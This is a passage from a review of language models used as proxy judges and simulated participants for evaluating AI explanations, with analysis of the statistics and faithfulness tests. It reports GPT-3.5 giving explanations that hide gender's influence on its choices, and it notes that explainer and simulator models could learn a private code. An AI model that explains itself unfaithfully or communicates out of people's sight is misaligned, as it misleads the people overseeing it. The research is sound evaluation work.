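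The results also depended on whether a model had access to its earlier questions and answers, much as a participant remembers them. Models with this memory generally agreed better with people, but their results varied more than when they answered most questions separately. The researchers also compared counting each run as a participant with averaging several runs into one simulated participant. Averaging improved agreement in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and memory setting and made no difference in the other three. This undermines the idea that separate runs resemble separate people, because averaging removes the variation between runs.

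### Why 38 answers from one model are not 38 participants

In their iris study, Wang and colleagues counted each model run as a participant. The 38 human participants classified six flowers under each of three conditions: with a LIME explanation, with similar flowers from the training data and the classifier's predictions for them, and with no explanation. The researchers then collected 38 responses each from GPT-4o and Mistral at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

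They compared the conditions with an analysis of variance, which produces a statistic called F. The larger F is, the less likely chance alone would be to produce such differences between conditions.

| Measure | F for GPT-4o | F for Mistral | F for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5,385 | 56.5 | 22.9 |
| Satisfaction | 6,071 | 84.5 | 28.9 |
| Completeness | 5,036 | 133.9 | 26.6 |
| Usefulness | 5,790 | 148.5 | 29.2 |
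| Trustworthiness | 5,636 | 147.5 | 21.7 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 125.9 | 6.5 |

On all five rating scales, people and both models distinguished having an explanation from having none. GPT-4o also distinguished LIME from similar flowers on all five scales, Mistral did so on four, and people on none. GPT-4o's F values are very large mainly because its answers varied little, so they are weak evidence that it is the most sensitive judge.

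With equal numbers in each condition,

F = n × (variance of the condition averages) / (average variance within a condition)

where n is the number of responses per condition, here 38. Suppose the three average ratings are 4, 4 and 3. Their variance is 0.33, so the top of the fraction is 12.7. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, F is 12.7. If the standard deviation is 0.1, F is about 1,270, although the averages are exactly the same.

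The reported figures imply that GPT-4o gave almost the same scores all 38 times. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of three averages is at most 5.33, reached when two are 5 and one is 1. Even with that variance, an F of 5,385 requires a standard deviation within conditions of only 0.19.

A significance test on 38 people uses the differences between them to estimate how much the result would change with another 38 people. The same test on 38 draws from GPT-4o estimates how much the result would change if the researchers asked GPT-4o again. It would hardly change, but this doesn't show how other readers would respond. Extra draws don't help, because they only estimate the same model's average rating more precisely. A difference of 0.05 points between two explanations is too small for any reader to care about. With a standard deviation of 0.19, that difference is not significant at 38 draws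 per condition, but it is highly significant at 1,000.

GPT-4o's distinction between LIME and similar flowers could therefore reflect a real difference that 38 people were too few to reveal, or a quirk of the model. The analysis may also have understated how well people distinguished the conditions. The same people rated all three conditions, but the test treated their ratings as coming from three separate groups. A test that compared each person's ratings across conditions would usually detect smaller differences.

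Accuracy gave the opposite result. People's accuracy differed significantly between having either explanation and having none, while GPT-4o's did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. GPT-4o probably did equally well almost every time, because an F of exactly 1.00 is what the formula gives when 113 of the 114 scores are identical and one differs. The prompt contained the flower's measurements and the average measurements of each species, which may have been all that GPT-4o needed. If so, its accuracy could not show whether an explanation was useful. GPT-4o's accuracy alone would suggest that the explanations made no difference, even though its ratings suggested a huge one.

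Wang and colleagues also compared the judges' scores directly. GPT-4o's ratings of LIME did not differ significantly from people's on any of the five scales, but its ratings did differ on four scales for similar flowers and on all five for no explanation. They conclude that language models are not yet ready to replace human judges.

### Comparing the order of explanations

Kenny and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing only how people and models rank the conditions. An error common to all the conditions does not change their ranking. Kenny and colleagues show that unequal errors don't change it either, as long as the model's errors on two explanations differ by less than the gap between people's averages for them.

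The difference between explanation types can be small. In one of the five adapted studies, people learned to judge whether someone was over the alcohol limit. They were right 63.6 per cent of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4 per cent after causal ones and 59.0 per cent after none. An error of about two percentage points could reverse the order of the first two results or the last two. Eight of the 14 models still reproduced the full order, even though their task used an invented rule with unnamed features to stop them relying on a known formula.

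Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, which have six possible orders. A random order matches the human one a sixth of the time and has a positive rank correlation with it half the time. Across these three studies, the 14 models produced 42 correlations, of which 39 were positive, whereas random orders would give about 21. This is good evidence that the models track something that people respond to, although the models' results are not independent because their training is similar.

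The results for individual models are less reassuring. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly in the alcohol study and in one where an AI system helped people estimate incomes. In the study where healthcare professionals improved a classifier's training data, the model's correlation with the human order was −0.5. Newer models were not consistently better. The average correlation over the five studies was 0.62 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for Claude 4.8 Opus, 0.71 for GPT-5.5 and 0.88 for the smaller GPT-5 mini.

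The uncertainty intervals for these correlations have the same limitation as the F values for GPT-4o. Kenny and colleagues calculated them by resampling the models' responses while keeping the human order fixed, as if the original studies had measured it without error. In a study of film recommendations, each model gave 77 sets of ratings, which they note are repeated samples and not 77 independent people. Gemma 4 31B needed the fewest samples before its order stabilised, but its average correlation with the human results was only 0.60, so stability did not guarantee accuracy.

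Models reproduced large differences between people's averages more reliably than small ones, as expected from the argument about the size of the gap. Across 26 pairs of conditions, the size of the human difference had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the share of models that put the pair in the same order as people did. The method is therefore least reliable for choosing between explanations of similar quality.

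### Giving simulated participants different identities

Describing a different person in each prompt makes a model's answers more varied, but the variation may not match that found among real people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people. On American social attitudes, no model predicted individual answers better than a table of the most common answer among people with the same details. On values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method.

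The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. Larger models exaggerated the differences too. A researcher who asked a model to play doctors and patients might find that the two groups want very different explanations, even if real doctors and patients mostly agree. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited users of an AI agent in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for comparison, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies.

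Giving the model detailed identities did not help much with simple behaviour either. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) reran 12 commercial studies in which 3,431 people had clicked on the part of a screen they would use for a given task. GPT-4.1's clicks were distributed significantly differently from people's in 53 per cent of the tasks. More specific identities, more random sampling and a newer model that reasons step by step brought no meaningful improvement. In trial runs, repeating a simulation three times gave nearly the same results. The researchers have a commercial interest in the question through their ties to UXtweak, which sells software for research with human participants. However, their comparison uses real studies and a large sample.

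Another approach is to train a model on real people's answers. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 counterfactual scenarios, some of them deliberately poor, such as advice to change one's age. They recruited 206 people online to rate the scenarios on eight qualities, and kept the answers of 196. They averaged the ratings and classed each average as low, medium or high. Without training on these ratings, GPT-4 chose the right class 63 per cent of the time. After training on four-fifths of the data, Llama 3 70B reached 85 per cent on the rest.

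That figure is inflated because the training data included the same scenarios with ratings of other qualities, and ratings of most qualities rose and fell together. When Domnich and colleagues kept six whole scenarios out of the training data, accuracy was still 81 per cent, but on only 48 ratings. For trust it was 50 per cent, the same as before training. The perfect score for understandability is also less impressive because no scenario averaged below 3.92 out of 6 and "low" was never the right answer.

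Domnich and colleagues also trained the model separately on the answers of each of four people with different patterns of ratings. It predicted the answers of three of them with 87 to 90 per cent accuracy and those of the fourth with 66 per cent. These tests, too, used scenarios that had appeared in training, and four people are too few to generalise from. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn some of the differences between people if it is trained on their answers. A researcher would therefore need to run a human study first, and could then use the model to extend it to new explanations.

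### Simulated participants who change between conditions

In a randomised experiment, the people who see one explanation are similar on average to those who see the other, so a difference in their answers is evidence about the explanations. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that this similarity is not guaranteed in simulated experiments, even when both conditions start from an identical description. A prompt that says only "a 30-year-old man" leaves nearly everything else about him unspecified. The model fills in the rest from the whole conversation, including the material that the experiment varies. It may therefore portray him as a serious athlete if he receives technical exercise advice and as someone less active if the advice is general.

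Lin and colleagues test for this drift with questions whose answers the experiment could not change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. For each question, they compare the answers under the two conditions using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | condition 1) − P(z | condition 2)|

Here z runs over the possible answers. If 60 per cent of the simulated people in one condition say they have a degree and 40 per cent in the other do, the distance is 0.2, and the experiment is comparing groups with different levels of education.

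Lin and colleagues tried this in a survey where a leading statement came before each question, and in conversations where an AI agent praised or criticised a book or film. The answers to the control questions changed in both settings, though the answers from two of the smaller models changed very little in the film conversations. Some of the measured distance is noise, because with 30 runs per condition and a question that splits people evenly, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10. The estimated effects of the statements and conversations also changed when they fixed more of each simulated person's characteristics, which is better evidence that drift matters.

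To fix them, they asked the simulated people further questions, added the answers to their descriptions and repeated the experiment with the fuller descriptions in both conditions. Details closely related to the topic usually reduced the drift. General demographic details such as income and education sometimes increased it, although these are the details researchers most often include.

The same problem could easily arise with explanations of AI systems, which Lin and colleagues did not test. A model told to play "a hospital employee" may answer as a statistician when it sees a table of Shapley values and as a nurse when it sees a plain sentence. The table could then get a higher rating simply because its reader was more technical. Researchers could check for this by asking each simulated participant about its job and training after it has seen the explanation.

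### Simulated studies as pilots

Some researchers simulate participants but have no human results to compare them with. Soyarar, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Evaluation Methodology of Explanation Strategies*, invented 100 film viewers, generated their viewing histories with a set of probabilities, and trained a decision tree to recommend films to each of them. Three language models then read a viewer's history and rated the explanations of the recommendations as if they were that viewer.

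The ratings generally rose with the amount of data about the viewer. The explanations may have improved, since the recommendations also became more accurate, or the models may have given higher ratings when they had a longer history to read. The three models also gave different answers about how persuasive the explanations were. GPT-3.5 answered most often that an explanation had changed its decision, while the other two rarely or never did. Soyarar and colleagues conclude that language models can evaluate explanations much as people do, but the study had no human participants, so its results can't support that conclusion.

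A more modest defence of simulated participants is that they can help researchers prepare a human study. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues point out that researchers who need clinicians often test early designs on lay people, whose reactions may be a poor guide to those of clinicians. They suggest using a model at this stage and involving clinicians once a design is nearly ready. Kenny and colleagues similarly propose using models to shortlist explanations that researchers can then test with people.

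This defence is reasonable for some purposes. A model can reveal that a question is ambiguous, that an explanation omits something the task requires, or that participants could answer correctly without any explanation, even if its answers do not vary as people's do. The researcher can then check each problem directly, and a false alarm does little harm.

A simulated pilot is much less suitable for deciding how many people to recruit, a common reason for running a pilot. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, a study needs about 63 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups. GPT-4o's understandability ratings had a standard deviation of at most 0.19, for which the same calculation gives two or three people per group.

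Using a model to drop explanations before the human study is riskier than using it to find faults in the study design, because a good explanation that the model ranks low is never tested on people. The risk is smallest when the differences between explanations are large, but a few human participants would probably notice those too. A model therefore helps most when suitable participants, such as clinicians, are scarce, but none of these reruns has yet shown that a model reproduces the differences that only specialists would see.

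## Tests against explanations whose correctness is known

The rating studies and the reruns of user studies both use people's answers as the standard. That standard fails for faithfulness, because people who read an explanation usually can't tell whether it describes what the explained model did. To test a proxy judge on faithfulness, researchers have to establish independently whether an explanation is correct and then check whether the judge's verdict matches.

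Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example of explanations that would fool most readers. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations cited skills or traits 85 per cent of the time, age 62 per cent, and never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. Each explanation sounds sensible on its own, so a recruiter and a proxy judge would probably both accept it, and a study of their ratings would find high agreement.

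Matton and colleagues generalised the swap into a measure of faithfulness. An auxiliary language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. A concept's causal effect is how much changing it shifts the explained model's answers. Its implied effect is how often the model's explanations include it as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of effects. The auxiliary model helps to run the test, but the explained model's own answers determine the causal effects.

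### Why agreement with people cannot establish faithfulness

If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that a reader can judge only how plausible an explanation is, a proxy judge that matches her ratings reproduces judgements of plausibility. When she wrongly accepts an unfaithful explanation, the proxy can agree with her only by making the same mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human-written reference answers for a similar reason. An explanation should be faithful even when the model's prediction is wrong, but a reference answer describes what the model should have relied on, which may not be what it did rely on.

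Simple arithmetic shows how little a high correlation with people guarantees. Suppose people's ratings correlate at a with true faithfulness, and the judge's ratings correlate at b with people's. The judge's own correlation with faithfulness can then be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If people can't detect faithfulness at all (a = 0) and the judge's scores correlate with theirs at 0.8, the judge's correlation with faithfulness can be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. If people detect it slightly (a = 0.3), the range is −0.33 to 0.81. A judge that correlates with people at 0.8 is certain to correlate positively with faithfulness only if people's correlation with faithfulness exceeds 0.6, and researchers can't know whether it does without an independent measure of faithfulness.

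Readers can catch some unfaithful explanations, such as one that cites a word missing from the input or argues for a different output from the one the model gave. A language model judge that matches readers may catch the same ones, but neither would catch the unfaithful explanation in the nurse example.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) finds a positive correlation between GPT-4o's ratings of plausibility and a causal measure of faithfulness on two datasets. But each data point is a whole language model, and the larger models tended to write better explanations. The correlation might help someone choose between models, but it does not show that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one. The paper also urges caution because the sample was small.

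Whether an explanation should be judged on faithfulness or plausibility depends on its use, as Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system needs faithful explanations, because a misleading one can lead to the wrong treatment. But a student who asks how to solve 2x + 5 = 15 needs clear, correct steps, whether or not the model found the answer that way. Ratings by good teachers would be a suitable standard for a proxy judge that grades explanations for students.

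*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that explanations of AI decisions should not aim to be plausible. The person who receives such an explanation wants to understand how the system reached its decision, whereas a system built to be plausible is designed to persuade her that the decision is correct. This objection is convincing for a loan refusal or a diagnosis, but weak for the algebra lesson, where the explanation is about the equation and not the model.

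### XAI-Arena: ratings of faithfulness without access to the model

In XAI-Arena (September 2026), Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared a proxy judge's ratings with people's ratings and with the results of experiments on the explained models. They trained four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on synthetic data and on real data about tumours, telephone customers and house prices. They then explained the models with five methods. SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE explain single predictions, while partial dependence plots and permutation importance describe a model as a whole. Partial dependence plots show how a model's predictions change with one feature, and permutation importance measures how much worse the model performs after a feature's values are shuffled.

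GPT-5.4 graded the explanations on the eight qualities and in the four roles described earlier, producing 17,252 records with 138,016 grades. The main analyses use the 9,988 records in which the explanation was text without a plot.

For the comparison with people, 48 online participants each rated six explanations of a prediction about one telephone customer. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report a rho of 0.693 between GPT-5.4's ratings and the participants', and describe the association as strong. Despite the number of participants, the correlation is based on only 32 pairs of average ratings, one pair for each combination of the four text-only explanations and eight qualities. Each pair consists of the average over all participants and the average over GPT-5.4's four roles.

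Much of that correlation could come from differences between the qualities being rated. Over the whole collection, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 out of 7 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also rate these explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the two sets of averages will tend to correlate even if GPT-5.4 can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Analysing each quality separately removes this problem but leaves only four data points. Rho was 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability. A random ordering of four items reaches 0.80 or more one time in six. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues treat the correlations as exploratory. The four explanations also came from only two methods, SHAP and DiCE, so even a perfect correlation might show only that GPT-5.4 and the participants preferred the same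 method. The faithfulness result has a further weakness because the participants could not inspect the models either.

The experiments on the models covered SHAP and LIME. One was a feature-removal test called MoRF ("most relevant first"), which removes features in the explanation's order of importance and records how the model's output changes. The score is the area under the curve of the drop in output, so a larger area should be better. Removing the features that matter should change the output quickly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues don't state whether a larger or smaller area is better, and some other studies measure the output that remains, for which a smaller area is better.

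GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a rho of −0.127 with this score. If a larger score is better, the explanations it rated as more faithful did very slightly worse on the test. The correlation was −0.004 for classification and −0.156 for regression, and neither was statistically significant. Whether larger or smaller scores are better, the ratings give almost no information about how well an explanation will do on the test.

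The same ratings correlated much more strongly with stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Rho was 0.749 for the stability of the feature ranking and 0.664 to 0.738 for two other versions of the measure. Stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness, since an explainer that always gave the same list of features would be perfectly stable. The correlation is also odd, because GPT-5.4 graded one explanation at a time and had no information about how the explanation would change with the input.

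A likely reason is that the prompt named the explanation method. GPT-5.4 rated SHAP 2.23 points higher than LIME for faithfulness, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP was generally more stable. These two differences alone could produce the whole correlation. If every SHAP explanation were more stable and rated higher than every LIME explanation, rho would be 0.75 with equal numbers of each, even if stability and ratings were unrelated within each method. GPT-5.4 may therefore have relied on SHAP's reputation. Calculating the correlation separately for each method would test this, as would swapping the names in the prompts.

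The prompt also named the type of model being explained, and GPT-5.4 rated explanations of logistic regression 0.81 points more faithful than explanations of neural networks. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the same 9,988 prompts, and its faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.71 with GPT-5.4's. Two judges with the same beliefs about SHAP and logistic regression would agree like this whether or not those beliefs were true of the particular explanations.

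The weak result on the removal test does not prove that GPT-5.4's ratings were wrong, because researchers dispute what such tests measure. Jacovi and Goldberg say the tests rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which they do not endorse. The assumption fails when either of two features would be enough to produce the same output. If a bank's model refuses anyone with a recent default or a very low income, and an applicant has both, removing the default does not change the decision, even though the default is a reason for the refusal. Sun adds that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanations.

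### Correct reasons that give useless advice

Researchers can avoid this dispute by explaining a system whose rules they know completely. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) used seven such systems. Four control access to software and documents, and three encode US eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. For every refusal, a program can work out exactly which facts caused it and which changes would reverse it.

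In one case, a family applies for public housing. Its assets exceed the limit of $100,000, and it owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation. That is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be refused because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. Let R₁, R₂, … be the minimal sets of changeable facts that are each enough, given the request, to cause the refusal, and let C be the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C contains at least one fact from every R set. If C contains no fact from one of these sets, changing C leaves that set intact and the refusal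 stands. Otherwise, the unchanged facts are not enough to force a refusal, so some change to C must reverse the decision. In the housing case, the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets is not recourse-valid.

In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough in 95 to 100 per cent of the refusals that had two or more correct reasons. In the seventh system, the reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact could remove them all.

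Twenty language models wrote explanations of the refusals, and three models served as proxy judges. Each judge received the rules, the case, the decision and one explanation, and answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5: whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall for the person refused.

Arunkumar V had each judge rate 2,800 explanations of refusals with more than one reason, and measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen recourse-valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that is not recourse-valid, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

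| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, would it work | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The low figures for true reasons are mainly due to the question. An exact check of whether an explanation named a true reason had an AUROC of only 0.49, so even a perfect judge of truth could not have identified the useless advice. The judges were also poor at judging truth, because they approved of nearly everything. Their ratings had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56 for distinguishing explanations that named a reason the system had applied from those that did not.

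When the question was whether acting on the explanation would work, accuracy differed greatly between judges. GPT-6 Luna was almost always right about which of two explanations was better, while Qwen3.8-27B was right only about two-thirds of the time. Size would not have predicted this, since Gemma-4-31B did far better than Qwen3.8-27B and is only slightly larger. A researcher without the exact answers could not have known which of the three to trust. The average ratings of GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B also ranked the 20 explainers almost exactly as the program did, with rho values of 0.99 and 0.98 respectively.

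The ratings of overall quality look surprisingly accurate, but some of that accuracy came from the previous question, which asked whether the advice would work. When GPT-6 Luna answered one question at a time, on 700 of the same explanations, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for whether the advice would work barely changed (0.96 and 0.97). A model that has just judged whether advice works apparently uses that answer in its next rating. Researchers should therefore not treat ratings collected in one prompt as independent.

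GPT-6 Luna's success also depended on having the complete rules in its prompt. It had to work out from them whether a proposed change would succeed, which takes reasoning but no hidden information. In XAI-Arena, by contrast, GPT-5.4 received a description of a trained model and could not calculate what that model would do with a different input. The result therefore supports using a strong proxy judge for explanations of written rules, but provides little evidence about explanations of neural networks.

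The study's standard is also lenient. An explanation counts as recourse-valid if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if it recommends the wrong one. Arunkumar V asked three small models to tell people exactly what to change, then applied their advice as written. It succeeded for only 59 to 64 per cent of the recourse-valid explanations. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, identified the facts each explanation cited, but this appears to have caused few errors. On a sample of 200, its reading led to the same verdict as the author's in 95 per cent of cases.

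### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

A faithful explanation of a mistake describes how the explained model went wrong, while a plausible one may hide the mistake. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how judges respond to a wrong answer accompanied by a convincing argument for it. Fourteen language models that accept images received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there.

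The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The researchers kept each image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain justification of the answer, step-by-step reasoning, and arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives the share of answers rejected, averaged over the 14 judges.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
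|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. It also made them more willing to accept correct answers, which raises the question of whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or simply more lenient. Cai and colleagues separated the two with measures from signal detection theory:

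d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R is the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater leniency. For the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84, so the judges became much more lenient but their ability to discriminate hardly changed. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the measures for each judge separately.

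Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7 per cent, because the gain on correct answers offset most of the loss on wrong ones. A validation study that reports only accuracy, or only a correlation over a mixture of good and bad items, could therefore miss that a judge has almost stopped rejecting anything.

The effect of an explanation depended on its content. Generic text that looked like an explanation but had nothing to do with the question made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter. Of the answers that judges had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted 36 to 39 per cent when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10 per cent when the generic text was added.

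These judges were weak on the main set, where they rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. But even on 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93 per cent of the time, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent. The effect was largest in the open models, at about 20 points on the main set. Two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation, although GPT-5.6 Luna was misled on a separate set of images.

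On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when instructed to be conservative or to answer the question before judging, but the effect varied greatly between judges. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a researcher can't assume that such a warning will work on a judge without testing it.

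Cai and colleagues' judges assessed answers, whereas a proxy judge usually assesses explanations. The same problem arises whenever grading an explanation accurately depends on detecting that the explained model was wrong. A fluent defence of a mistaken diagnosis could get high marks for clarity and coherence, and its fluency could also keep the judge from detecting the mistake.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

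Researchers can ask a language model to predict the explained model's behaviour from an explanation, rather than ask for its opinion of the explanation. This is forward simulation with a language model in place of a person. The language model still has to interpret the explanation, but the score depends on how well its prediction matches the explained model's actual behaviour.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI popularized the approach in 2023 with explanations of individual neurons, the units that make up a neural network. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every token of a text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes their method. A language model writes an explanation of what activates a neuron. Using only this explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.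 For example, if a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 6, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 10, 0 and 5, the score is 0.97.

A correlation measures how well an explanation describes when a neuron is active, but not how well it describes the neuron's effect on the model's output. Bills and colleagues therefore compared the scores with a test that needs more computation, in which they changed the neuron's value and measured the effect on the output. They found that the simulation score was a reasonable proxy. They also acknowledged that scores were lower when the model being explained was larger, and that many neurons responded to several unrelated things, which a short explanation can't capture.

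Later studies kept the score, but many use it to evaluate explanations of the features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many components that are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), Gemini Flash predicts each feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper concludes that choices in the evaluation pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. *NeuronScope* (2026) still explains neurons and computes the same correlation on held-out texts.

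*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a simulation score and the verdicts of a language-model judge, which agreed with people 81 per cent of the time. Reporting both is useful because the judge may make the same mistakes as people, while the simulator may misread a good explanation.

A simulation score can also be high when the explanation contributed nothing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines how the choice of test texts makes this possible. The usual score pools the tokens from all the texts, and such a correlation splits into two parts:

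r = η η̂ r_b + √((1 − η²)(1 − η̂²)) r_w

Here r_b is the correlation between the texts' average actual and predicted activations, and r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting those averages. η² is the share of the variation in actual activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Suppose half of the actual variation lies between texts, so η is 0.71, and a simulator gives every token in a text the same prediction, so η̂ is 1. If its averages correlate with the true ones at 0.9, it scores 0.64 even though it cannot tell which tokens in a text activate the feature. Pooling good and poor explainers inflates a judge's correlation with human judgements in much the same way.

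*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. First, the score must be higher than that of every simple rule that ignores both the explanation and the wording of the text, such as one based on token position. Second, when the simulator receives a different feature's explanation, its score must fall to the level of those rules or below.

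Prior knowledge can inflate the score as well. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested explanations of classifiers that predicted diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. A language model used each explanation to predict whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output. Guessing would be right half the time. Explanations from a language model that had never examined the classifiers scored 0.74, higher than those from any method that had examined them. The model that wrote these explanations could evidently rely on general knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes.

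Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending dataset, the score of the uninformed explanations fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to guessing. The average over the three datasets fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text.

For a harder test, they used Crafter, a computer game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and avoids monsters. They trained three players with different preferences: one looked for diamonds, one collected items and one avoided fighting. General knowledge of the game doesn't reveal which player is being explained. A language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do after a specific change to the situation. The researchers made each change, ran the player and counted the correct predictions. A language model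 also rated the explanations from 0 to 1 for how informative, relevant and fluent they were.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Informative | Relevant | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, after general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
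| The same, after testing each claim on the player | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The ratings distinguish readable text from raw output, but not accurate explanations from inaccurate ones. The version that tested its claims had far more correct predictions than the untested one, but almost identical ratings. General reflection, in which the language model reconsidered its draft without running the player, made no real difference. A proxy judge that only reads the explanation is similarly limited, because it doesn't run the player either.

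The score of 0.46 does not mean that 46 per cent of the statements in those explanations were true. Kim and colleagues tested each explanation on its own predictions, so one that made a few simple claims might have faced an easier test than one that described a whole strategy. They acknowledge that using the same set of situations for every explanation would make the comparison fairer. They also used the same language model to write the explanations and derive the predictions, and they tested no human readers.

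The result also depends on which model does the simulating. Arunkumar V gave six language models explanations of refusals and asked which facts they would change. When the explanation named only one of several reasons, the models chose enough facts to reverse the decision in 1 to 4 per cent of trials. When it named every reason, they did so in 11 to 96 per cent. All six did better with the fuller explanation, so the two explanations ranked in the same order for every model, but the size of the benefit depended almost entirely on the model. Arunkumar V does not treat these results as evidence about people.

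A simulator might predict accurately from an explanation that no person could use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers systems in which one model describes an internal state in words and a second model reconstructs the state from the description. If the two models learn a private code, the reconstruction can be accurate even though the description is gibberish to people. This risk is greatest when researchers train the explainer to raise the simulator's score. Accurate predictions show that an explanation contains information about the explained model, but researchers still need human readers to test whether people can understand that information.

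## How the evaluation can become circular

A proxy judge can give a wrong score without any circularity. If it gives the same explanation 3 one day and 5 the next, it is inaccurate, but its errors don't favour any explainer and mostly cancel out over many explanations. If it scores long answers too highly, it has an ordinary bias, which helps every explainer that writes at length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models gave high scores to long medical answers even when the answers belonged to different questions. Scoring more explanations doesn't remove a systematic bias, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) points out, because the errors all go in the same direction.

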